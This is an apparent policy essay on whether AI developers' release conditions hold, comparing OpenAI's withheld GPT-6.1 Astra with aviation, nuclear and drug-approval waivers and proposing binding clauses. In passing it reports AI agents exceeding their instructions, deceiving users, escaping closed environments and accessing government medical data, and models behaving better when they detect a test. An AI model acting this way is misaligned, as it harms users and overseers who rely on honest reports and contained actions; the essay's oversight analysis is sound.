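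The predecessor chosen for comparison, GPT-6 Astra, had attacked targets in the British institute's simulations, so matching it would not have shown that GPT-6.1 was safe.

OpenAI deserves credit for cancelling a product shortly before an event where it might have launched it. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But OpenAI lost less than it would have by cancelling a first flagship. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and OpenAI had released two other GPT-6 models the week before. The company lost an upgrade and some time, but it kept the underlying base model, which it intended to use for later versions, so most of its investment was still usable.

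In mid-November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear whether the company reported its results on the same two tests. Even if it did, outsiders could compare them only with GPT-6 Astra's, because OpenAI had not published GPT-6.1's failing scores or the standard it missed. They therefore can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard, met a lower one, or did well because OpenAI had trained it on similar tasks. In September, Barez had warned about the last possibility and called for evidence that any improvement holds beyond the tests that exposed the problem.

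### The three cases compared

| | Claude Opus 4, 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition beforehand | Protect the weights to the ASL-3 standard | Halt development at the Critical level until safeguards are specified; release only if they "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | An internal bar, apparently for staying within scope and reporting honestly |
| Public? | Yes | Yes | No |
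| Numeric? | No | No | No number published |
| What threatened the release | Tests could not rule out a dangerous ability to help with weapons | Tests showed a Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks | Two results worse than the previous model's |
| Who decided | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Did the model or its safeguards change? | Anthropic added ASL-3 safeguards | Yes: more training, monitoring and limits on access | OpenAI planned further work on the same base model |
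| Did the condition change? | Yes, eight days before release | No, although OpenAI had announced a rewrite | Unknown |
| Outcome | Released | Released, with advanced cyber features restricted | Cancelled |

None of the three decisions involved missing a published number. GPT-6.1, the only model withheld, was also the only one with an unpublished release condition, so publishing a condition does not explain that decision. Three cases are too few to conclude that private conditions work better, and GPT-6.1 was the easiest of the three to give up because its predecessor was already on sale.

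The first two cases began with a dangerous ability, which calls for stronger safeguards but doesn't by itself block a release. A company can add a filter, a monitor or limits on access, and then argue that these are enough. GPT-6.1, by contrast, had a fault in its own behaviour. An agent that deceives its users is harder to sell, because the fault affects ordinary customers as well as the public. OpenAI's commercial interest therefore partly matched its safety concerns.

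### Willing to withhold a model, or bound to

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 showed that the company was willing to withhold a model, but not that it was bound to. A rule binds a company when its leaders want to release a model that the rule forbids and can't remove or reinterpret the rule in time. No public information suggests that OpenAI's leaders wanted to release GPT-6.1 after seeing the results.

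Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a release condition stopped a release or the company's leaders would have stopped it anyway. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive reads the failed permissions test, agrees that the agent is unsafe and cancels the release. The 1% limit may have had no influence. The public would learn more about whether the limit constrains Larkfield if the chief executive considered the agent safe and the company still couldn't release it.

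The framework might have bound OpenAI to some extent. If GPT-6.1 was at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, its tendency to exceed its instructions could have led to severe cyber harm, and OpenAI would have needed sufficient safeguards against it. But the company's leadership decides what is sufficient. The White House had no say over GPT-6 Astra either. An official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed it of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The state-law complaint about Astra concerned missing risk tiers and could not have taken the model off the market.

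Jackson's main argument is that cancelling GPT-6.1 looked like the right decision, but a private company should not have been the one to make it. Jackson mentions that OpenAI repeatedly failed to contain its models and apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. The argument also applies to other developers, because each has a financial incentive to offer the best model available, and companies that are behind have even more reason to ignore a warning. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

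Jackson rejects the idea that the cancellation was a publicity stunt to make the technology look powerful, partly because investors had begun to react badly to talk of unsafe models. This seems right, though Jackson's main argument doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. Even a sincere company can replace its leaders, run short of money or face a rival that releases first. Anthropic promised to pause unilaterally and later withdrew the promise.

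A government decision might not have been better. The British institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra 25 days after the release, and a regulator with the same evidence might have been no faster. A regulator could also have approved GPT-6.1 if OpenAI hadn't shared the two bad results. The argument for outside control is strongest where the regulator can run its own tests before release and refuse permission when evidence is missing. Without those powers, it would mostly review what the company told it.

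### The cases outsiders don't see

These three cases can't show how often companies keep their conditions, because they are not a random sample. Outsiders learned about the Claude Opus 4 change because Anthropic published it and critics compared the versions, and about Astra's Critical rating because OpenAI announced it. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the GPT-6.1 decision, but Jain gave the paper an interview, so OpenAI was evidently willing to explain the decision publicly.

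Other cases leave little public trace. A model may fail a test in March, improve with retraining, and pass in April before anyone outside the company has heard of it. In that case the release condition has worked as it should. A safety team may also propose an internal limit, learn that the next model will not meet it, and drop the limit before anyone writes it into a policy.

Suppose companies had twenty doubtful releases in a year. In twelve, they fixed the model and it met the original condition. In five, they quietly relaxed an internal limit. In the other three, they publicly announced that they were withholding the model. The public would see only the three cases of restraint, although the companies had relaxed limits more often than they had withheld models. If employees instead leaked the five relaxed limits and the twelve fixes stayed private, the companies would look worse than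 they were.

Dated copies of published frameworks help outsiders detect only some changes to release conditions. Because the old texts still existed, Zhu could trace changes that companies never mentioned. Outsiders have no earlier text to compare when the standard is internal, like the one GPT-6.1 failed to meet, unless independent assessors working inside the company can see the standard before the test.

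## What happened to binding conditions in other industries

Exceptions to safety rules are easier to study in older industries because official investigators can demand memos and question managers after a fatal accident or a disputed drug approval. The investigators' records, and the public record of a change in aviation law, show how officials made exceptions to four binding conditions.

### The space shuttle's launch constraint

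Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle. Each was made of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas, the second as a backup to the first. Under a 1977 NASA rule, most of the shuttle's systems had to be able to survive a failure. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the PRESIDENTIAL COMMISSION on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces how the joints came to break this rule.

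Tests showed that pressure inside the booster bent the joint open, so the backup ring might not seal. In December 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. The joint therefore no longer met the 1977 rule, and NASA headquarters waived the rule on 28 March 1983, seven days before the next launch. Two managers told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that launch go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

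Shuttles then came back with burnt O-rings. NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. They calculated that gas could burn at most 0.090 inches into a ring, and a laboratory ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. They approved more flights on the basis of this 0.005-inch margin.

In spring 1985, a shuttle flight damaged a backup seal in one of its boosters, which meant that the primary seal had failed. That July, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center placed a launch constraint on the next flight and all later ones. A launch constraint marks a problem serious enough to stop a launch unless someone justifies flying anyway. According to the Rogers Commission, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, both imposed the constraint and regularly waived it. The shuttle flew six times under the constraint in the next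 six months, and four of those flights had more burnt or leaking seals.

Challenger launched on 28 January 1986 with its booster joints at 31°F. The coldest earlier flight had been at 53°F. The night before the launch, Thiokol engineers warned that the cold could stop the O-rings from sealing, but company executives and Marshall's managers rejected a delay, according to NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center. A seal failed and all seven crew members died.

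The launch constraint applied to the part that later failed, the shuttle's booster joints, but it bound nobody, because the person responsible for keeping the boosters on schedule could waive it alone. The booster managers had also not told senior shuttle officials how dangerous the joints were, so nobody above them could question the waivers. Each safe landing made the next waiver look more reasonable, even when the flight had produced new evidence of the fault.

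### Davis-Besse and the order that stayed a draft

In 2001, the owner of the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina noticed traces of boric acid around nine of the nozzles in a reactor's lid. The acid comes from the cooling water, so it suggests a leak. Further tests found 47 signs of cracking in those nozzles, according to a draft order by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A nozzle that cracks all the way round can shoot out of the lid and let the cooling water escape.

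The NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, preferred to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff therefore drafted an order to shut the plant down. In *Issuance of an Order for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, Collins, the head of the reactor office, cited further cracking at a similar plant. FirstEnergy insisted that the reactor was safe to run. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the NRC then shelved the order and accepted a shutdown on 16 February 2002.

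Inspectors found cracked nozzles, and in March they found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about four inches by five through six inches of carbon steel, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Only the vessel's thin stainless steel lining still held back the cooling water. Congress's audit office, the GAO, called the damage the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

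The NRC's inspector general blamed the six-week delay largely on staff concern about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the agency's chairman, Meserve (2003), called the delay "slight". Speaking for all the commissioners, he accepted part of one of the inspector general's five findings and rejected the rest as unfair and misleading.

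Meserve had a point about the delay, since the corrosion had been visible since at least 1998, an inspection in December would have found nearly the same hole, and nobody was hurt. But the argument over whether the reactor could safely run until February was about cracks, not corrosion. An inspection deadline also protects against dangers nobody has thought of, so an estimate of the known risk can't show that postponing the inspection is safe.

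### Aducanumab and the second route to approval

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, removes a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two large trials of the same design to test whether the drug also slowed patients' decline. It stopped both in March 2019, when an early analysis predicted failure. In the full data, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, but the drug had no benefit in the other trial.

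In November 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven who voted said no, and one was uncertain. The FDA still approved the drug in June 2021.

It did so by a different route, accelerated approval. *Review of the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), explains that this route lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate endpoint, a marker thought to predict a benefit to patients. The marker here was the amount of amyloid in the brain. The drug clearly reduced it, but the advisers had not voted on whether this would help patients. Three of them resigned after the approval, according to Drug Discovery and Development.

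The inspector general later found that the FDA had departed from good practice by using analyses outside the original plan when it switched approval routes, AJMC (2025) reported. Congressional investigators counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year, according to Fortune (2022). The number may be higher because the FDA's records were incomplete.

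The law offered two routes to approval, so the FDA did not strictly waive its usual requirement. Congress could reasonably want an easier route for people with a deadly disease and no good treatment. The problem is that the FDA chose the route after seeing the results. In effect, after the drug failed one test, the FDA judged it by another that it was already known to pass. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024, before any further trial had confirmed that it helped patients.

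### The deadline for Boeing's cockpit alerts

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false sensor reading triggered the flight control system and a false stall alarm distracted the pilots. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that gave manufacturers two years to modernise their cockpit alerts. From 27 December 2022, the U.S. Code barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from certifying a new airliner unless its alerting system distinguished warnings from less urgent messages and helped the crew decide what to do first.

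The 737 is a 1960s design and doesn't meet this standard. By 2022, two versions still awaiting approval, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, were going to miss the deadline. AviationPros' *Congress Clears FAA to Certify Boeing 737 MAX 7, MAX 10 Unchanged* reports that Boeing lobbied for relief and its chief executive hinted that it might otherwise cancel both planes. Its unions warned Congress about jobs. Two of the company's critics proposed an upgrade that would have cost Boeing at least $1 billion, but the idea won little support.

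In December 2022, congressional leaders put an exemption into a $1.7 trillion spending bill. Members had to accept or reject the whole bill, and rejecting it would have shut down the government. The chair of the House committee that had investigated the crashes objected, as did the victims' families. One bereaved father said Congress had acted "without hearings, without data, without scrutiny". Pilots' unions were divided.

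The exemption covered any plane whose manufacturer had applied for approval before 27 December 2020, which included both of Boeing's. In return, Congress required two safety improvements across the whole MAX fleet, at Boeing's expense: a third source of data on the angle at which the plane meets the air, and a switch to silence false stall and overspeed alarms. Canadian and European regulators already intended to require both, so Boeing conceded less than it might appear.

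This was a renegotiation, though not necessarily a bad decision. Some pilots fly several versions of the 737, and giving them the same alerts in each may be safer.

The case for urgency looks weaker now. In 2022, approval of the MAX 7 seemed likely in early 2023, and Boeing expected approval of the MAX 10 in late 2023 at the earliest. The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 and the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, nearly four years after the original deadline. Boeing might have been able to build a modern alerting system in that time, though nobody could have been sure of that then.

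The deadlines for the two improvements run from the certification of the MAX 10. From October 2027, the FAA may not issue an airworthiness certificate for a newly built MAX without the improvements, and from October 2029 no MAX may fly without them, under the plan in the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). Airlines will have to refit their existing planes by then, and some may ask Congress for more time.

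### Conditions that held

Boeing failed to get a different exemption for the MAX 7. The system that keeps ice off the plane's engines could overheat the engine inlet and cause parts of the housing to break off. Senator Duckworth (2024) warned that the debris might pierce the cabin or make the pilots lose control. The Associated Press (2024) reported that Boeing had no fix ready, so in December 2023 it asked the FAA to exempt the plane from the relevant safety standards. Boeing did not expect a permanent fix until 2026.

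On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The fault was unrelated to the anti-ice system, but it drew attention to Boeing's safety record. Duckworth, who chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, publicly urged the FAA to refuse the exemption, and Boeing withdrew its request on 29 January, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA approved the MAX 7 two and a half years later, after requiring a redesigned anti-ice system (FAA, 2026).

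The FAA never ruled on the request, so nobody knows whether it would have refused. The condition also protected only passengers on planes not yet flying. Hundreds of MAX jets with the same fault stayed in service, and their pilots had to remember to switch the system off, as a union spokesman complained in The Chronicle's *Under pressure, Boeing drops request for 737 MAX 7 safety exemption*.

The NRC had agreed to wait six weeks for an inspection at Davis-Besse, but it was much firmer after the discovery of the hole. It required FirstEnergy to get its approval before restarting the reactor and withheld that approval until March 2004, keeping the plant shut for two years.

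European regulators also disagreed with the FDA about aducanumab. In December 2021, a committee of the European Medicines Agency recommended refusing the drug because the results of its two trials conflicted and nobody had established that removing amyloid helped patients. Biogen withdrew its European application the following April. The European regulators had largely the same evidence as the FDA, so the evidence alone did not determine the FDA's decision.

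The FDA has enforced a condition of accelerated approval too, but slowly. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that a later trial confirm the benefit. The trial failed in 2019, but doctors could go on prescribing Makena until 2023. The FDA withdrew its approval that year, after two advisory committee meetings, according to Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program*.

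### What separated the cases

| Condition | Who could lift it | How long it took | Public at the time? | Who bore the cost of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle seals | The manager who imposed it | Renewed flight by flight | No | NASA | Waived |
| Davis-Besse inspection | NRC officials | Weeks | Draft order not published | FirstEnergy | Postponed |
| Aducanumab, US | FDA officials | Seven months after the vote | The vote, but not the change of route | Biogen and hopeful patients | Approved by another route |
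| MAX crew alerts | Congress | Months | Yes, but the final text only days before the vote | Boeing, its workers and airlines | Changed |
| MAX 7 anti-ice system | FAA | Boeing gave up within two months | Yes | Boeing and airlines | Held |
| Davis-Besse restart | NRC | Two years | Yes | FirstEnergy | Held |
| Aducanumab, Europe | European regulators | Months | Reasons published | Biogen and hopeful patients | Held |
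| Makena | FDA | Four years | Yes | Patients taking an unproven drug | Held, late |

Boeing, FirstEnergy and Biogen each stood to lose money from waiting, both in a case where the condition held and in one where it gave way, so the cost of waiting explains little of the difference. A company will nearly always press for an exception when a delay is expensive. The difference must therefore come from the people it presses and their position.

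What happens if the regulator does nothing matters a great deal. In 2001, Davis-Besse could keep running unless the NRC issued an order, so the plant stayed in operation while the argument continued. From March 2002, it needed the NRC's agreement to restart, and further argument delayed FirstEnergy. Makena's makers also benefited from a slow process, because the drug stayed on sale until the process ended. Thiokol's engineers faced the same difficulty the night before Challenger's launch. Robert Lund, a vice president at the company, later testified that they had found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would not work, when normally they had to prove that a launch was safe.

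The default initially favors a release condition for an AI model, because the model stays unreleased until any argument about it is settled. A restricted release changes that. If Larkfield gives its agent to twenty customers while it investigates the failed permissions test, the customers will come to depend on the agent, and the safety team will have to justify withdrawing it.

The power to waive a condition also has to belong to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. Mulloy could lift the shuttle constraint without asking anyone outside the project. Boeing had to persuade either a separate agency or a majority in Congress, which took months and gave opponents time to organise. However, a higher authority isn't always stricter. The FAA had no power to ignore the crew-alerting deadline, but Congress could change the law, and it had jobs and orders to consider as well as safety.

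Publicity helped to block the anti-ice exemption because opponents had a document to criticise and a few weeks to do so. But months of public debate did not save the crew-alerting deadline. One reason may be that a piece of engine hitting the cabin is easier to picture than a poorly organised set of alarms. Another is that lawmakers voted on the crew-alerting exemption only as part of a bill they could hardly reject, whereas the anti-ice request to the FAA stood alone. Boeing also made that request a few weeks before another MAX lost a panel in mid-air, and might have got the exemption if the panel had stayed on until March.

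A longer discussion can help or harm, depending on whether the product is in use in the meantime. NASA's managers had one night to consider the warning about cold weather, and a longer discussion before the launch might have saved the crew. The discussion of Makena took four years, which helped the seller because the drug stayed on sale.

### Why the comparison is limited

Inquiries tend to follow failures rather than waivers that worked out well, so they make exceptions look more dangerous than they usually are. The inspector general's review of accelerated approval is less prone to this bias because it also covered drugs that had caused no scandal. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) reports that the review raised concerns about 3 of the 24 approvals it examined, including aducanumab's, but found no malfeasance or systemic problems. The review mostly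 examined procedure, however, so its findings don't establish that the drugs work.

Some exceptions are also right. In two of the three approvals that worried the inspector general, FDA leaders had argued that a refusal might leave the company without funding and end research into a disease with no good treatment. That harm matters, and a rule with no exceptions wouldn't account for it. It is too early to judge the crew-alerting exemption, because the FAA certified the MAX 10 less than two months ago. Even a good outcome wouldn't show that Congress decided well, just as the shuttle's six safe landings didn't show that Mulloy had.

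The FDA, FAA and NRC could also each keep a product off the market or shut it down, a power that AI regulators mostly lack but that a licensing law would give them. Their record is therefore better evidence of how such a licence might work than of how a company's promise to itself might. The shuttle is the closest match for that kind of promise, because NASA both operated it and judged whether it met the conditions.

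The largest difference between these industries and frontier AI is in measurement. NASA's engineers could measure a burnt rubber seal to a thousandth of an inch. Biogen compared its drug with a placebo in thousands of patients. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the MAX 10 made nearly 1,000 test flights before approval. Unlike a rubber seal, a language model may behave better when it detects a test.

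AI safety tests are more likely to be faulty than physical measurements, so a company that wants to release a model can more easily dispute a result that blocks it. This makes release conditions harder to enforce. Sometimes the company will be right, so a higher share of requested exceptions may deserve approval than in aviation or medicine, but the people deciding will find it harder to tell which ones.

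## Drafting a condition that survives a failure

A company that asks for an exception after a failed test may have learned that the test was wrong, or it may have learned nothing and only reached the point where keeping its promise costs money. Economists have studied the second situation since the 1970s, and their work helps show which clauses belong in a release condition.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

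Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the basic problem, time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan that is best when someone makes it may not be best to carry out later, even if nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams there. If people build houses anyway, protecting them with dams becomes the sensible choice. The builders can foresee this, so the announcement doesn't stop them.

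Larkfield's 1% limit on unauthorised actions has the same weakness. In January the promise reassures customers and gives the engineers a reason to work hard on permissions. By June Larkfield has already had most of those benefits, and keeping the limit mainly delays the release. The board may then want to drop it, even if it was sincere in January. Engineers who expect the board to drop the limit will also put less effort into permissions, which makes a failure more likely.

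Putting the promise in a contract doesn't solve the problem if the parties can agree to change the contract. Suppose Larkfield promises its largest customer $50 million if it ever releases a model that missed a floor. In June the customer wants the new model as much as Larkfield wants to sell it, so the customer cancels the promise in exchange for a discount. Both are better off, but the people the model might harm had no part in the deal.

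Mathias Dewatripont studied contracts of this kind in 1988. In his model, an established firm signs a contract with its union to convince a possible rival that it would fight for the market. Once the rival has entered, the firm and the union may both prefer to rewrite the contract, so the rival has reason to ignore it. Dewatripont showed that such a contract can still have some force if the firm knows things the union doesn't, because the union can't be sure that a proposed change is in its interest. That is a fragile basis for a safety promise, so it is better to make the promise to someone who gains nothing from the release.

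Also in 1988, Oliver Hart and John Moore examined contracts that can't cover every future event. A buyer and a seller know that they will renegotiate once they learn more, and that a court can check only some of what happened between them. Each tends to invest too little beforehand, because the other will capture part of the benefit. Release conditions that use words such as "adequate" have a similar gap. A court or trustee can check whether an agent failed eight of 500 tasks much more easily than whether its safeguards were adequate.

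### When breaking the condition pays

Whether a company keeps a condition depends partly on a simple comparison. Let G be the extra profit from releasing now instead of after a repair. Let F be the penalty for breach, p the chance that someone imposes it, and L the other losses the company expects, such as departing customers and staff. A company that cares only about money keeps the condition if:

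**pF + L > G**

The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November, so the company took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

Total revenue greatly overstates the gain from a release, however. Most of that money came from models already on sale, which would keep bringing in revenue during a delay, and some customers would buy the new model later. Serving a model also takes expensive computing, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. Suppose a three-month delay cost a company of this size 1% of its revenue, and half of that would have gone to computing. G would then be $85 million, still 85 times the maximum fine for one violation.

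A larger fine could change the result. At the same rate of revenue, the European Union's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion. If the chance of paying it were just over 4%, the expected fine would exceed the $85 million.

Where fines are small, L has to be large. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. L was high because the model's faults would have annoyed paying customers, and G was low because its predecessor was already on sale. A model that serves its customers well but occasionally helps a terrorist is a harder case, because customers have little reason to leave.

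The comparison also omits the motives of individuals. Many people at AI companies care about safety for its own sake, which adds to L, but an executive whose bonus depends on the launch may gain personally while the shareholders pay the fine. The penalty also may not apply, because a company that can lawfully change its condition never has to break it. The clauses on changing a condition therefore matter at least as much as the size of the fine.

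### Telling a correction from an excuse

A ban on all changes would be a mistake, because the people who write a condition early know the least about the danger. Larkfield's board chose a 1% limit because its engineers estimated that one unauthorised action in 100,000 does serious damage. If records from older agents now showed that the true figure was one in 300,000, the board's tolerance of one serious incident a year would allow a limit of 3%. Keeping the 1% limit would mean withholding a useful product for a reason the board no longer believed.

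A company may learn after a failed test that one of its limits was too strict, but if it is unbiased, it should also find that some limits were too lenient. If every such late discovery permits a release, the company's wish to release is probably influencing its judgment.

Three questions help to separate an evidence-based revision from a renegotiation.

Nobody can directly observe whether a company would have made the change if the model had passed, but the company can arrange its work to make the answer clearer. Larkfield could review its incident records in May, before anyone has seen the test results. If it suspects some test tasks are faulty, it could have a reviewer check all 500 without telling them which eight the model failed.

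*Does the change rest on evidence other than the failed result?* The records from older agents count as such evidence. None of the new model's eight violations did serious damage, but that doesn't count, because we would expect none in eight even if the original estimate of one in 100,000 were correct.

*Did someone without a stake in the release approve the change?* Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board has to approve any change management proposes, but the directors have a stake in the release because they are responsible for a company that wants to sell its models.

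Company documents can be hard to judge by these questions. In 2024, for example, Anthropic changed its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help into a "checkpoint". Reaching the threshold would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards, whereas reaching the checkpoint leads to further testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. According to the changelog, the company had come to believe that the level of ability it first considered did not need its stricter safeguards. The revision may well have been sound, but the entry gives no evidence for that belief.

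Version 3.0 also includes a form of the right principle. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making its safety goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The promise covers the goals in its public roadmap, which the company says are not hard commitments. The word "simply" also weakens the promise, because a company that has missed a goal can usually find another reason to change it.

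Larkfield's move to 3% would meet the second standard, since it rests on separate evidence. It would fail the first if the board looked at the old records only after the June test. The new limit might still be correct, because a failure prompts people to look for mistakes. The safest response is to adopt the new limit for the next model and hold this one to the old limit. That avoids having to decide whether the board was sincere, though the resulting delay may prove unnecessary.

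### Closing the ways out

A developer can soften a condition in at least six ways, and each calls for a different clause:

| Way out | Clause | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the number | A weaker limit applies only to models whose training starts after its publication | A developer that expects to fail can weaken the limit early |
| Redefine the test | An outsider holds the original test, and the model must pass it whatever tests the developer adds | An outdated test may block a good model |
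| Retest until the model passes | The developer gets one official retest, with new tasks and a stricter standard | The developer can practise privately on similar tasks |
| Call the release restricted or internal | "Release" includes any use beyond testing and repair | The model can still do harm during testing |
| Point to a rival | A rival's release changes nothing for a model already in training | Customers may move to a more dangerous product |
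| Replace the decision-maker | The company can't dismiss the person who holds the veto, and a vacancy counts as a refusal | The person may be weak or mistaken |

Delaying when a weaker rule takes effect is an old idea. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could pass economic policy rules that take effect only after two years, so officials would have little chance to change them for short-term reasons. AI companies give themselves more freedom to change their rules. Anthropic, for example, promises to publish a new version of its policy "prior to or on its effective date", so a weaker rule could apply on the day the public first sees it.

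A fixed delay of 90 days would give critics time to object, but a company could wait 90 days and then release the failed model. Applying the change only to models whose training starts after it is made prevents this. The clause then has to define a new model by its base model, or the company could retrain the old one for a week and give it a new name. The clause also has to cover changes to itself, or the board could repeal the delay one day and lower the limit the next.

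Dated publication makes all of this checkable, but if Larkfield publishes its test tasks, they may end up in the model's training data. It can instead give the tasks to an outsider and publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash proves that the file is the original, but not that Larkfield deposited only one, so the outsider also has to keep a public list of deposits. If the release rule is vague, the company can still interpret it as it likes later, even if it published the rule early.

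Tests also become outdated. When Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance, it explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. That is a good reason to add better tests, but a poor one to drop the old test after a model has failed it. Under the clause in the table, a developer can use a new test to block a release that the old one would have allowed, but not to approve a model that failed the old one. If the old test is broken, the developer needs a procedure for correcting it that doesn't depend on the model's score.

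Each extra attempt makes a false pass more likely, and a company has no reason to disclose extra attempts, so a retest limit depends on someone counting them. An outsider can count official runs, but not every practice run on an engineer's computer. Using new tasks for each official test reduces the benefit of practice but doesn't remove it, because a model can learn the style of a test without seeing the questions.

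Calling a release "internal" matters more now that developers give their best models to their own staff as agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that such agents have escaped closed environments and reached outside systems before independent experts had examined the controls. Engineers have to run a model to repair it, so banning all internal use would be impractical. The clause should name the permitted purposes and require that the model stay in a closed environment.

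The clause about rivals is the hardest to defend. A company that waits while a careless rival sells a similar model may lose money without making anyone safer. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy compromises by requiring extra approval when the company's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers already create. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then both approve the Risk Report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the responsible officer. But Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each model, so the extra approval may not coincide with a release.

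### Waiver records, vetoes and bonds

A public waiver record should state who granted the exception, which requirement the model missed, the reasons, any dissent and an expiry date. The company should publish it before the release, while objections can still affect the decision. Publication makes a waiver more embarrassing, but the embarrassment fades as waivers are repeated. NASA's managers waived the shuttle's launch constraint flight after flight, and a public list of routine waivers could make the next one look normal. A company can also avoid the record by calling its decision an interpretation of the requirement instead of a waiver.

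An outside veto is stronger because the company can't proceed until somebody else agrees. It works only if the veto holder has no stake in the release, has access to the evidence and doesn't fear dismissal. Those requirements conflict to some extent. The people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies or hope to, and a complete outsider may depend on the company to explain the results. A veto also gives a private person power over a product that many people want, without making that person answerable to them.

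A strict veto can also be wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes rigid and mistaken commitments among the dangers of AI agents that can bind themselves, and companies face much the same danger. Suppose attackers are shutting down hospitals and only the withheld model can find the flaw they are using. The company would probably break a condition that had no exception for this, and might then find it easier to break the next one. An emergency exception limited to named users and a few weeks does less damage.

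A financial bond directly raises the cost of a breach. The company places money with a trustee, who pays it out if the company releases a model that hasn't passed. Suppose a three-month delay would cost Larkfield $60 million. A $200 million bond would outweigh this on its own if the chance of forfeiting it were above 30%.

Larkfield's customers could agree to give up their claim in return for the model, as in the example of the $50 million promise. The money should go to a recipient that can't make that deal, such as a public fund that the trustee must pay under fixed instructions. Somebody still has to decide whether a breach occurred, and a large bond gives the company another reason to produce a flattering test result, so a bond is most useful when an outsider runs the test. A bond also ties up money that a small developer may not have.

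### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI has recently begun to let outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards. Apollo is putting six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

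The assessors' published terms cover access and reporting but list no power to delay or block a release. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and it will publish its requests and any refusals. It can also take concerns to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings.

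Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which includes any model awaiting release. If the assessors found in December that such a model had failed an important test, they could tell the committee but not the public. Charnock and colleagues argue that escalation to an oversight body is valuable only if the body is independent enough and has the authority to compel action. OpenAI's board can reverse its management's decisions, so a warning could lead to a block, but only if the company's own directors agreed.

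Critics have focused on access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow assignments. Von Arx added that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce agrees that its own access isn't "employee-like". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

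In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. This seems fair. OpenAI calls this a first phase and could still keep the promise later, but within two months a broad public commitment had become a set of narrower contracts.

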